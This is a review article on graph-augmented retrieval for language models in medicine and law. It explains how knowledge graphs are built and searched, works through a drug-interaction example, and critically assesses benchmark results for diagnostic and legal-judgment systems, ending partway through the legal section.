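# Graph-augmented retrieval in medicine and law: reliability and assurance

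## How graph-augmented retrieval works and why medicine and law use it

Graph-augmented retrieval gives a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, facts from a knowledge graph before it answers a question. A knowledge graph stores things (a drug, a disease, an article of a statute) as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. Researchers propose the method for diagnosis support and legal judgment because both depend on chains of linked facts, and because a doctor or lawyer needs to trace an answer to its source. Many researchers call it GraphRAG, short for graph retrieval-augmented generation, though the name first belonged to a specific Microsoft system.

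### Text retrieval and the links it can miss

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge can be out of date and does not include a hospital's records or a law firm's files, and the model sometimes produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Text retrieval (called ordinary, vector or naive RAG in much of the literature) adds a search before the answer. *Graph RAG in the Wild*, an account by Collarana, Pack and colleagues of seven applications from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes the basic version. Software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector. The system then fetches the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and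 adds them to the prompt, the text that the language model receives.

Similarity search works well when one passage contains the answer, but less well when the answer lies in a relation between two passages that resemble neither each other nor the question. Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give citations as their example in *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an early survey of the field. A similarity search finds papers on the right topic but doesn't show which of them cites which. Questions that need two or more linked facts are called multi-hop questions, and they are the main reason for adding a graph.

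### From documents to an answer

A knowledge graph is a collection of triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses notation similar to t = (h, r, o), where h and o come from a set of entities and r from a set of relations. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so triples can form paths.

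The first step is to build the graph from triples. People can write triples by hand, convert them from an existing database by rules, or have a language model read passages and list the facts in them. A careful builder stores each triple with an identifier of the passage it came from, called its provenance. The builder also has to decide whether to use a schema, which is a fixed list of the kinds of nodes and relations the graph may contain, or let the language model invent the kinds as it reads. Where precision matters, Collarana and colleagues recommend a schema that people have checked, and they accept that someone then has to maintain it.

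When a question arrives, the system links it to the graph by finding the nodes the question mentions. A doctor may type the brand name Zocor when the graph uses the generic name simvastatin. Software handles this by matching keywords or comparing embeddings.

The system expands outwards from those starting nodes. One common rule is to retrieve every node within a fixed number of links, often two; another is to retrieve the shortest path between two entities in the question. Some systems instead let a language model choose each next link until it judges that it has enough information, which Peng and colleagues describe as slower but often more accurate. A system can also skip this expansion by having a language model translate the question into a formal database query, which returns the matching part of the graph.

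Expansion usually fetches far too much, so the system ranks what it has found and discards most of it. Peng and colleagues write the whole procedure as a probability. For a question q, an answer a and a full graph K, the exact expression is a sum over every possible subgraph G:

p(a | q, K) = Σ p(a | q, G) · p(G | q, K)

No system can compute this for a graph of useful size. Even 100 triples form 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁰. In practice the retriever picks a single subgraph, G*, and the model answers from that:

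p(a | q, K) ≈ p(a | q, G*) · p(G* | q, K)

The approximation depends heavily on the retriever. If G* lacks the triple that decides the answer, the model can supply it only from its training, and the graph then does not support the answer.

Most rankers score relevance to the question, not reliability. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives a quality score to each triple in a graph built from Chinese diabetes guidelines: Q(t) = λ · SchemaConf(t) + (1 − λ) · EvidScore(t). SchemaConf measures how well the triple fits the schema. EvidScore combines agreement between several models, support in the source passage and human checking. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. A weakness of this weighted average is that a triple that fits the schema perfectly but has no evidence still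 scores 0.5 when λ = 0.5.

Language models take text as input, so the system turns the remaining triples into text. It may fill in a sentence template for each relation, print a table of links, or use a code-like format. It then puts this text in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer. A hybrid system also adds ordinary text passages to the prompt.

### A worked example: two drugs and an enzyme

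Suppose an oncologist wants to prescribe adagrasib, a cancer drug, to a patient who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and asks a system whether the two can be combined. The correct answer is no. PDR, a drug reference for prescribers, lists the combination as contraindicated because adagrasib strongly inhibits CYP3A, a family of enzymes that breaks down simvastatin. Simvastatin can then build up in the body, putting the patient at risk of muscle damage (myopathy), its severe form rhabdomyolysis, and acute kidney failure.

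Now suppose that the hospital's document store holds separate prescribing information for each drug and nothing about the pair. A graph from those documents could contain these triples:

| Triple | Subject | Relation | Object | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adagrasib | strong inhibitor of | CYP3A | A, on adagrasib |
| 2 | simvastatin | sensitive substrate of | CYP3A | B, on simvastatin |
| 3 | simvastatin | contraindicated with | strong CYP3A inhibitors | C, on simvastatin |
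| 4 | simvastatin | at raised exposure, risk of | myopathy and rhabdomyolysis | C, on simvastatin |

The system links the question to two nodes, adagrasib and simvastatin, and searches for the shortest path between them:

adagrasib → strong inhibitor of → CYP3A ← sensitive substrate of ← simvastatin

Both arrows point at the enzyme. A search that followed arrows only forwards from simvastatin would reach CYP3A and stop there, so the search has to ignore direction or start from both ends. Simvastatin's immediate neighbours add triples 3 and 4. After ranking, the prompt might read:

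> Answer the question from the facts below and give the number of each fact you use. If the facts do not settle the question, say so.
>
> Fact 1: Adagrasib is a strong inhibitor of CYP3A (passage A).
> Fact 2: Simvastatin is a sensitive substrate of CYP3A (passage B).
> Fact 3: Simvastatin is contraindicated with strong CYP3A inhibitors (passage C).
> Fact 4: Raised exposure to simvastatin carries a risk of myopathy and rhabdomyolysis (passage C).
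>
> Question: A patient takes simvastatin. Can the patient start adagrasib?

A model that reasons correctly from these four facts advises against the combination and cites the passages, which the oncologist can open.

Text retrieval could miss the link because of how manufacturers word their warnings. The prescribing information for Lupin's simvastatin tablets (Lupin, 2023) rules out taking them with strong inhibitors of CYP3A4, the main member of the CYP3A family, and gives as examples certain antifungals, antibiotics and antivirals and the drug nefazodone. The 2020 version names a dozen drugs and drug groups, including the antibiotic clarithromycin but not adagrasib. If the oncologist had asked about clarithromycin, the passage would have matched by name and the graph would have added little. For adagrasib, the deciding sentence is in a passage about enzymes that never mentions simvastatin,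 and that passage may be left out of the prompt in favor of others on adagrasib's dose, side effects and use in cancer.

However, a text search system that fetched more passages, or ran a second search on the enzyme, might find both halves of the answer. A model that had learned about adagrasib in training might also supply both. If the document store included PDR's entry, a single passage would contain the whole answer. How much the graph adds depends on what the documents contain and how good the text search it is compared with is.

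The path also leaves out part of the pharmacology. According to *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, a decision table by Malone, Horn and other university specialists, clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels by inhibiting both the enzyme and a transporter that carries the drug into the liver. A retriever that returned only the shortest path would give the right warning but omit the transporter's role.

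### Three kinds of graph

The same pipeline can run on very different graphs, and much depends on who or what wrote the triples.

People compile curated graphs. The largest in medicine is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which holds more than 4 million concepts from over 180 source vocabularies, according to *CUICurate* (2026). One of those vocabularies is SNOMED CT, a hierarchy of clinical terms. The US drug regulator, the FDA, publishes a similar but smaller resource, a list of drugs that act on particular enzymes and transporters, for clinicians to consult alongside the prescribing information. A legal counterpart is the citation index, where each link records that one judgment cites another. Legislation already has a structure. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) explains that statutes contain articles, articles contain paragraphs, and amendments create and end versions, so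 a builder can work from the top down and need not infer the structure from prose.

The drawback of curated graphs is that they were built for other purposes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MedRAG* that UMLS classes were too ambiguous and coarse to use directly in diagnosis. *CuraView* (2026) notes that the standard vocabularies also contain no facts about the individual patient. The survey *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026) lists restricted and fragmented coverage among the main limits of existing medical graphs.

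In the second design, a language model extracts the triples from documents. This suits uncurated material and costs much less than expert labour. Collarana and colleagues used an open model, Gemma-2-27B, to extract a graph from four EU banking laws. They report that graphs from language models contain more errors than graphs from reliable structured sources. Hu and colleagues say that triples are hard to extract from clinical guidelines because the terminology is dense, some statements are far more general than others, and guidelines often leave unclear which evidence supports which recommendation.

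Microsoft's GraphRAG, introduced in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), is designed to answer questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are, which can't be answered from a handful of passages. A language model extracts entities and relations from each chunk of text to form a graph, and writes short descriptions of them. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are clusters of closely connected nodes, and divides these into smaller ones. The language model summarizes every community, building the higher-level summaries from the lower ones. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system drops the drafts that score zero, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer.

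Summarizing a cluster is very different from looking up a path between two drugs. A cluster summary can give a good overview of a body of case law and still omit the one exception that decides a case. A result for one design is therefore weak evidence about the others. The shared name GraphRAG hides these differences, so some authors specify which meaning they intend. Ongris, Darari and colleagues, in *Benchmarking KG-based RAG Systems*, use it for the general idea and state that they do not mean Microsoft's system, which they left out because its infrastructure demands were impractical.

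### Why medicine and law adopt it

Medicine already has controlled vocabularies that supply nodes for a graph and standard names for them. A graph can also help distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 795,000 people in the United States die or are permanently disabled each year after misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases, and they argue that existing retrieval systems give vague or wrong answers when several diseases share the same symptoms. A search for cases that resemble the patient's will return all of these diseases, but a graph can link each one to the features that set it apart, so that the retriever fetches the differences. Guidelines also suit a graph because a recommendation typically relates a condition to a treatment and to the circumstances in which the treatment applies.

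So far, the interest is mostly confined to research. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* that work integrating knowledge graphs has grown recently, but that the field as a whole is still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled evaluations.

The case for graphs in law starts with the cross-references between legal texts. Collarana and colleagues give the example of a bank asking whether a 65% risk weight, which affects how much capital the bank must hold, also applies to financial-sector companies that it reports in the exposure class "corporates". The answer depends on how the law classifies those companies and whether it excludes them from the rule. This information is scattered across different sections of the legal text, but a similarity search tends to return passages about risk weights.

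Lawyers also often need the wording of an article as it stood on the day of a contract or an offence, but old and new versions are so alike that embeddings barely separate them. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025), from the Brazilian Senate, describes a graph that keeps each article as a single node through every amendment and links it to a separate dated node for each version of the text. A question about a given date then leads to exactly one version.

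Case law raises a similar problem. Courts reason from precedents, but a higher court may reverse a judgment on appeal. The text of the reversed judgment does not change, so a text search can return it as if it were still good law. If a graph links the judgment to the appeal decision, the system can retrieve the reversal along with the judgment.

Both professions also want answers they can check. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) presents this as a general advantage of the method, because users can audit an answer by viewing the relations the system followed. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the path only records what the retriever fetched. It does not show whether the model based its answer on those triples or on something from its training.

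These reasons all rest on how medical and legal knowledge is structured. They make it plausible that a graph helps, but their predictions need to be tested. If they are right, graph-augmented retrieval should produce fewer confusions between similar diseases than text retrieval with the same model and documents, fewer citations of repealed provisions or reversed judgments, and faster or better checking by professionals. Simpler methods can also address some of these problems. For example, labelling each passage with a date and filtering the search by date would prevent many errors from outdated versions without a graph. A fair test should therefore compare graph-augmented retrieval with a well-made text system rather than a naive one.

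### Where errors can enter

Every step of the pipeline can introduce an error, but some errors affect more answers than others. A wrong triple can affect the answer to every question whose path crosses it, for as long as it stays in the graph, while a mistake the model makes in writing an answer affects only that answer.

When language models build a graph, they extract some relations of the wrong type or in the wrong direction, as Hu and colleagues note. If triple 1 were reversed, so that CYP3A inhibits adagrasib, the path between the two drugs would remain but would lose its meaning. Extraction can also add relations that no document contains. Edge and colleagues describe it as a form of summarising whose relations may not appear explicitly in the text, so the passage recorded as a triple's source may not state it. Zhao and colleagues deliberately prompt a language model to add distinguishing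 symptoms for each disease because the patient records alone are insufficient. Such triples may well be true, but a doctor cannot trace them to a source passage in the records.

Good sources can also disagree. Lupin's 2020 prescribing information lists the antibiotic erythromycin as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, while the table in the FDA's *Drug Development and Drug Interactions* classes it as a moderate inhibitor of CYP3A. A graph that draws on both contains two ratings for the same drug, and someone has to decide which one the retriever returns.

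Inconsistent names cause failures that are harder to notice. If one document has "CYP3A" and another "CYP3A4", a builder who merges only nodes with identical names gets two enzymes and no path between the drugs. Edge and colleagues match names exactly, but argue that duplicates do little harm in their system because they usually land in the same cluster and summary. That doesn't help a path search, which needs the nodes themselves to be connected. Even in UMLS, which is curated, *CUICurate* describes overlapping concepts, ambiguous wording and inconsistent links. Terms in the question can also be linked to the wrong node, since clinical notes are full of abbreviations and colloquial terms. "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and choosing the wrong one sends the search to the wrong part of the graph.

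During expansion and ranking, the retriever may stop one link short or drop the deciding triple as irrelevant. A safety check can fail in a worse way, because finding no path between two drugs could mean either that they do not interact or that nobody has recorded the interaction. The system needs a way to tell the model which is the case, or a rule for abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence is too weak.

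Triples also lose detail, because a bare triple has no slot for a dose, a date or an exception. Malone and colleagues treat the combination of clarithromycin and atorvastatin differently above and below 20 mg of atorvastatin a day. The triple (atorvastatin, interacts with, clarithromycin) omits that threshold, so a model given only the triple has to guess the threshold or ignore it. A builder can attach such conditions to the link, or a hybrid system can supply the original passage, but either works only if the conditions are kept during ranking and conversion to text.

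In the last step, the model writes the answer. It may overlook a triple in a long prompt or add a claim that none of the evidence supports. The usual measure for this step is faithfulness, which is whether the evidence the model received supports each claim in the answer. Faithfulness does not measure whether that evidence was true. If the graph wrongly grades adagrasib as a weak inhibitor, a faithful answer may tell the oncologist to go ahead.

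## Benchmark tests of medical systems

Most of the evidence for graph-augmented retrieval in medicine comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Developers run the same language model with and without the graph and compare the scores. The gain depends heavily on the baseline, since a model with no documents is much easier to beat than one with a good text search.

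### Linking patient records to the literature

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Graph RAG*, built MedGraphRAG, whose graph has three layers. The top layer holds entities from the user's own documents, which in the tests were hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised patient data. The middle layer comes from 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks, and the bottom layer is the UMLS vocabulary. A language model gives each extracted entity a name, a type and a short description, which the software embeds as a vector φ(e). It then links an entity in the records to one in the literature if the cosine similarity of their vectors (1 when they point the same way) reaches a threshold:

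cos(φ(e₁), φ(e₂)) ≥ 0.5

The same rule links the literature to the vocabulary, so an entity in a patient's record can come with a source and a definition. However, the threshold only tests whether two descriptions are similar, so a trial of a drug in adults could become the "reference" for a note about a child who takes it. Hu and colleagues' score for each triple in their diabetes graph is stricter because it counts support in the source passage.

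For the search, a language model summarises the graph of each chunk of text under fixed headings such as symptoms and medication, and the software groups similar summaries into broader ones. The system works down from the broader summaries to the graph that best matches the question. It takes the 60 entities closest to the question, adds their neighbours and drafts an answer. It then goes back up through four or five layers, revising the draft with each broader summary. Answering a question takes about 70 seconds.

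The models are old by now: a GPT-4 version from June 2023, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families from 2023 and 2024. Their accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, was as follows (in percent):

| Model | No retrieval | Text retrieval | Microsoft's GraphRAG | MedGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.1 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 88.4 |
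| Llama 3 8B | 59.8 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 59.0 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.7 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.7 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 65.5 |

GPT-4 gained 13.1 points over no retrieval but only 3.2 over text retrieval. Across all nine exam sets in the study, GPT-4 averaged 5.3 points more with MedGraphRAG than with text retrieval, and 0.3 points more with Microsoft's GraphRAG. The gain therefore came from MedGraphRAG's particular design, since using a graph barely helped GPT-4 by itself.

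The preprint, also titled *Medical Graph RAG* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), starts from Microsoft's GraphRAG, which scored 88.9% on MedQA, and adds the parts of the design one at a time. Accuracy rose to 90.4% with a new way of splitting documents and describing entities, to 91.1% with the links to literature and vocabulary, and to 91.3% with the new search. On PubMedQA, whose questions are about research papers, the links made a much larger difference, raising accuracy from 78.5% to 81.8%.

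On two sets of health claims to be fact-checked, GPT-4 also scored 12 to 15 points higher with graph retrieval than with no retrieval. The graph's middle layer included the evidence publications for both test sets, so part of that gain came from having the right documents.

Seven clinicians and five laypeople also rated longer answers. On questions from the exam sets, MedGraphRAG scored 94 for correctness against 91 for the next best system, and 86 against 77 for citation recall, which is roughly how fully the citations support the answer. The competitors were three systems that also write answers with citations, so these ratings are not a comparison of the graph with text retrieval.

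### Separating similar diseases

Zhao and colleagues designed MedRAG for diseases that share symptoms. Its graph has four tiers: broad categories, subcategories, diseases, and features such as symptoms and affected body parts. The categories group diseases by how similar they look in a patient, so the developers could not reuse the standard international classification of diseases. *CuraView* lists a different system, also called MedRAG, which compares text-retrieval set-ups on a benchmark called MIRAGE.

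MedRAG splits a patient's description into features and matches each one to similar features in the graph. Each match counts as a vote for the nearest subcategory. The system then takes the subcategory with the most votes and gives the model the distinguishing features of all the diseases in it, along with records of similar patients. For example, lumbar canal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back) and sciatica have similar symptoms, but sitting usually eases stenosis and makes sciatica worse. If the vote picks the wrong subcategory, the model receives the distinguishing features of the wrong diseases.

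The graph also suggests follow-up questions. MedRAG scores how well a feature f separates diseases:

σ(f) = (n − 1) / deg(f)

Here n is the number of features and deg(f) is the number of links feature f has. In a graph with 101 features, a symptom linked to ten diseases scores 10 and a symptom linked to only one scores 100. MedRAG gives priority to questions about features with high scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on chronic pain patients from a Singapore hospital, with 33 possible diagnoses. The models had similar patient records with and without the graph, which makes the comparison fairer than one with no retrieval. Adding the graph raised accuracy on specific diagnoses from 60.4% to 73.2% for GPT-4o and from 43.4% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini gained only 4 to 5 points and got worse at naming the broad category, with GPT-3.5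 Turbo falling from 83.0% to 70.6%. The researchers suspect that the fine distinctions confused these smaller models.

The hospital test set was small because the developers held back only a tenth of the dataset's 551 patients. The scores of 66.0% for MedRAG and 54.7% for the best competing retrieval method are consistent with 35 and 29 correct answers out of 53, a lead of six patients. The percentages for FLARE, another competitor, are consistent with a total of 31 patients, which suggests that the developers did not score every system on the same cases. On a much larger set of synthetic patients, MedRAG beat the best competitor by only 1.2 points (68.0% against 66.8%).

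Much of the gain also came from features that a language model had added, which a doctor cannot trace to the patient records. When the developers removed these features, accuracy on the hospital set fell from 67.9% to 49.1%.

To test the follow-up questions, Zhao and colleagues hid the most telling features of each case. Accuracy was 52.8% with all of them hidden and 66.0% with none hidden. These figures show how much the missing facts matter, but not how often MedRAG asked for them. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the questions directly, using a language model to judge how many items on a reference list each system asked about. With 20 questions per case, Claude Sonnet covered 64% of the list on its own, 66% with a similar multi-step method that had no graph, and 72% with a graph. The graph therefore seems to add about 6 points, so the evidence for it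 is not limited to the tiny hospital sample.

### Two ways to search a graph of rare diseases

Both of these systems fix the search method in advance. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models for facial phenotype associated rare genetic disease* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods on the same graph. The graph covers genetic diseases that affect the face and has 6,143 nodes and 19,282 relations from 509 publications. Software extracted the entities, and people identified the relations between them.

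With generated queries, the language model writes a database query in Cypher, and the database returns exact matches. With vector search, a separate model finds the genes, symptoms and other entities in the question and adds them to the graph as a node. The system embeds the graph and fetches the nodes most similar to the new one, together with their neighbours.

The eight models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, three sizes of Claude 3, Gemini Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each diagnostic question gave a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, mutation and facial features. One, for instance, described a five-year-old Turkish girl with a mutation in the gene CHD7, whose correct diagnosis is CHARGE syndrome. The researchers used 100 published cases that were in the graph and 100 from GMDB, an expert-curated database, that were not. They put each case both with four answer options and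 as an open question, repeated every question five times, and checked the answers by hand. Average accuracy across the eight models (in percent) was:

| Test | No graph | Generated queries | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases, with options | 75.0 | 87.9 | 92.9 |
| Published cases, open | 54.6 | 75.7 | 87.7 |
| GMDB cases, with options | 71.4 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| GMDB cases, open | 41.8 | 48.3 | 63.6 |

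Vector search did better on average than generated Cypher queries on all four tests, for two different reasons. Gemini Pro could hardly write a valid Cypher query, and on open questions about published cases its accuracy fell from 25.2% with vector search to 1.2% with generated queries. Without Gemini Pro, the two methods were nearly level on those questions, at 86.3% and 87.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did slightly better with generated queries. On the open GMDB questions, however, vector search still led by about 10 points without Gemini Pro. An exact query finds nothing when the graph lacks the patient's disease or uses a different term, whereas vector search can return something close.

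In a separate test of 100 factual questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, vector search covered more of the expected answer than generated queries did on three of the four question types. Song and colleagues attribute this to vector search treating the genes ARID1A and ARID1B as similar, which exact queries do not. This helps with vague associations, but it is a risk when a diagnosis depends on which of two similar genes has the mutation.

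The published cases mostly test lookup, because the graph already contained them. The GMDB results are more informative about new patients, but the best average on open questions in that set was only 63.6%.

Song and colleagues defined consistency as the share of the five repeats that gave the most common answer, so three identical answers out of five count as 60%. Both methods made answers more stable, except for Gemini Pro with generated queries, where there were too few valid answers to measure. With generated queries, GPT-4o's consistency was 99.0% with answer options and 96.2% without them. With vector search, it was 98.6% and 95.8%. The 99.0% appears under vector search in a figure caption, but the difference is negligible either way. The graph also made accuracy less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Across six temperatures, the standard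 deviation of accuracy for three GPT models fell by 54% on average.

Consistency was similar on both sets of cases even though accuracy was much lower on GMDB. The same question tends to retrieve the same evidence, so a graph with a wrong triple can produce the same wrong answer five times. A hospital therefore could not treat agreement between repeated answers as evidence that they are correct.

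### When a wider graph lowers accuracy

One way to try to fill gaps like those in the rare-disease graph is to add more facts. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (January 2026) tested the effects of changing a graph's scope. They built one graph from research abstracts on type 2 diabetes, one from abstracts on Alzheimer's disease, and one from abstracts on both. They kept only causal relations, such as insulin resistance causing inflammation.

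They then wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 100 joint questions came from the graph on both diseases. The 110 overlap questions came from similar facts in both the diabetes graph and the Alzheimer's graph. Many overlap questions ask for the direction of a cause or for two causes at once. Seven models answered with no graph, with single graphs and with combinations of graphs. The averages below, in percent, are calculated from the accuracy Anuyah and colleagues report for each model.

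| Evidence given to the model | Joint questions | Overlap questions |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 86 | 53 |
| Diabetes graph | 80 | 51 |
| Alzheimer's graph | 83 | 56 |
| Diabetes and Alzheimer's graphs | 82 | 53 |
| Graph on both diseases together | 82 | 48 |
| All three graphs | 82 | 52 |

On the joint questions, every graph lowered average accuracy. On the overlap questions, only the Alzheimer's graph helped, and widening it often removed the benefit. Moving from the Alzheimer's graph to all three cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B from 64% to 55% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 56% to 48%. Mixtral 8x7B was an exception, scoring about 10 points higher with either the Alzheimer's graph or all three than with no graph. Anuyah and colleagues blame true facts about the right diseases that don't answer the question. Their test may exaggerate this effect, because they took many of the wrong answer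 options from neighbouring nodes in the graph, so extra triples could mention the wrong options as well as the right one.

Anuyah and colleagues recommend choosing a graph whose scope matches the questions, but their results only partly support this. The joint questions were drawn directly from the graph on both diseases, yet that graph lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%, slightly worse than the Alzheimer's graph. A matching scope guarantees that the deciding fact is somewhere in the graph, but the retriever still has to find it and leave out the rest. The study used only one retrieval set-up and did not try stronger ranking, so a better retriever might have worked with the wider graphs. Each condition also had only three runs, at different temperatures, so small differences between models mean little.

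Their analysis of 33 errors on the overlap questions fits the earlier worry about direction. Nine answers reversed cause and effect, and eight put a two-step chain in the wrong order. Both kinds of error concern information that labelled links are meant to supply.

### Clinicians' ratings of treatment answers

Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of whether a written answer is complete or contains unsupported claims. In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to judge written answers on both points. Chinese patent medicines are ready-made preparations used in traditional Chinese medicine. The researchers gathered 142 publications, including 113 randomised trials, and split them into 1,294 short passages. A language model extracted the facts, and people checked them before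 they were added to the graph. Each fact was linked to its source passage, and where publications disagreed, both statements were included.

This system avoids the problem Gemini Pro had with Cypher. The model only identifies what the question is about, and the software fills in a database query the developers wrote in advance. The developers also instruct the model to use only the retrieved facts and to indicate when they are insufficient.

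DeepSeek-Flash answered 80 questions with the graph and without it. Three specialists in traditional Chinese paediatrics rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 5, accuracy averaged 3.05 with the graph and 2.02 without it, and completeness averaged 3.11 with the graph and 2.42 without it. The specialists found at least one unsupported factual statement in 11 of 78 answers without the graph (14%) and in none with it.

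The absence of unsupported claims is encouraging for a system that has to be traceable, but accuracy was only 3.05 out of 5, and the scores varied widely between questions. A system can avoid unsupported claims by often reporting insufficient evidence, which can leave a doctor without an answer. The comparison also favoured the graph, because the researchers wrote the questions from the same publications that went into it, and 20 of the 80 questions asked about the source of the evidence, which a model without documents can hardly answer. A text search over the 142 publications would have been a much stronger baseline. The ratings also do not measure whether the recommended medicines work, since the specialists judged the answers against the collected literature.

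Li and colleagues also let five physicians try the system for 10 to 15 minutes. All five said they found the publication behind an answer, and four found the exact passage. The sample is very small, but the trial tested whether people can trace an answer back to its evidence, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### From exam questions to patients

An exam question includes the relevant facts and usually a short list of answers. Won, Kook and Jo (2026) point out in *Think Like a Doctor* that patients often begin with a vague complaint such as "my belly feels weird", and the doctor has to work out what to ask. In Song and colleagues' study, removing the answer options lowered the scores of models without a graph by 20 to 30 points.

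A graph also omits some diseases that patients have. Won and colleagues built a graph of 338 diseases and found that it covered about 74% of the emergency patients in MIMIC-IV whose records named a specific disease. Their main tests used only patients with diseases in the graph, although they separately tried adding the missing diseases. A hospital cannot select its patients this way, so a benchmark score should be reported with the share of real cases that the graph covers.

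Weak baselines can inflate the gains reported for graph-based retrieval. According to *MedJudgeRAG*, putting retrieved documents before a medical multiple-choice question can make a model less accurate, so beating basic text retrieval may be weak evidence that a graph helps. Wu and colleagues compared MedGraphRAG with a standard text-retrieval tool, but they tuned the depth and size of MedGraphRAG's search on MedQA, one of the benchmarks they report. Neither Song and colleagues nor Li and colleagues included a text-retrieval baseline, so their gains combine the benefit of having relevant documents with the benefit of arranging them as a graph.

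Developers also tend to change several things at once. In *Mapis*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used MedGraphRAG's method to build a graph for diagnosing polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder. They report 6.55% higher accuracy than a single language model on hospital data. But Mapis also divides the work among several specialised agents that follow an international guideline step by step, and this alone could explain the improvement.

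It is less clear whether the gains will persist with newer models. They shrink on MedQA, where MedGraphRAG beat text retrieval by 17.4 points with Llama 2 13B but by only 3.2 with GPT-4. Anuyah and colleagues also gave their questions to ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models scored 98% and 99% on the joint questions, which a graph could barely improve, but only 70% and 63% on the overlap questions.

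On rare diseases, by contrast, the stronger model gained more from retrieval. Vector search added 12.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 23.6 for GPT-4o on open-ended questions about GMDB cases. Much of GMDB is private, so even strong models had probably seen little of it in training, and GPT-4o made better use of what the search returned. Better models may therefore not need graphs for textbook knowledge but still gain from them on rare diseases or a hospital's own records, unless a good text search over the same material works just as well.

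## Benchmark tests of legal judgment systems

Legal benchmarks for these systems mostly test how well a program predicts what a court decided. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) gives a typical definition of this task for criminal cases. The program reads a description of the facts and predicts a judgment j = (a, c, t), where a is the applicable article of the law, c is the charge and t is the prison term. A graph could help by linking the facts to similar decided cases, and those cases to the articles the courts applied.

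Accuracy on charges and articles usually means an exact match with the court's full set. If a court convicted someone of theft and fraud and the system predicts only theft, it scores zero. F1 gives partial credit. In this example, the one charge the system predicted was correct (precision 1), but it found only half of the court's charges (recall 0.5), so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. For prison terms, developers report the average error in months.

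### Joining articles to decided cases

*Leverage Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model for Law Article Recommendation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CLAKG, a graph of Chinese criminal law used only to predict which articles apply to a case. One part holds the 452 articles and 3,405 key phrases, such as "accepting bribes", which a language model extracted and legal experts reviewed. The other part holds 997 judgments. Each judgment is linked to the articles the court cited and to up to five of the phrases.

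For a new case, the language model picks up to eight phrases from the list. The software collects every article linked to at least one of them and scores each article a against the chosen phrases K:

score(a) = Σ cos(emb(a), emb(k)), summed over every phrase k in K

The embeddings come from a neural network trained to predict which links exist in the graph, so they reflect an article's connections and not just its wording. The five best articles go into the prompt with summaries of past cases that applied them. The model must choose one of the five or report that none fits. This rule stops it from inventing an article, but it also means the model cannot choose the right article if it is not among the five.

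The test used 173 judgments. Accuracy with GPT-4 was as follows (in percent):

| Evidence given to GPT-4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9 |
| Text retrieval by keyword | 59.7 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 17.9 |
| LightRAG | 63.6 |
| CLAKG, articles only | 67.6 |
| CLAKG, articles and past cases | 69.4 |

LightRAG is a general-purpose system that extracts a graph of entities from any collection of text. CLAKG's lead over LightRAG was only about seven judgments with articles only, and adding past cases gained about three more. The past cases may have added little because 36 of the 85 articles in the test set had no past case in the graph. With Llama 3.1 405B, the full graph raised accuracy from 61.9% to 78.6%, a much larger gain of about 29 judgments.

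Microsoft's GraphRAG did far worse than no retrieval. It suited the task poorly because picking one article out of 452 requires exact provisions, not summaries of themes. The text baseline was also basic, matching keywords instead of using embeddings.

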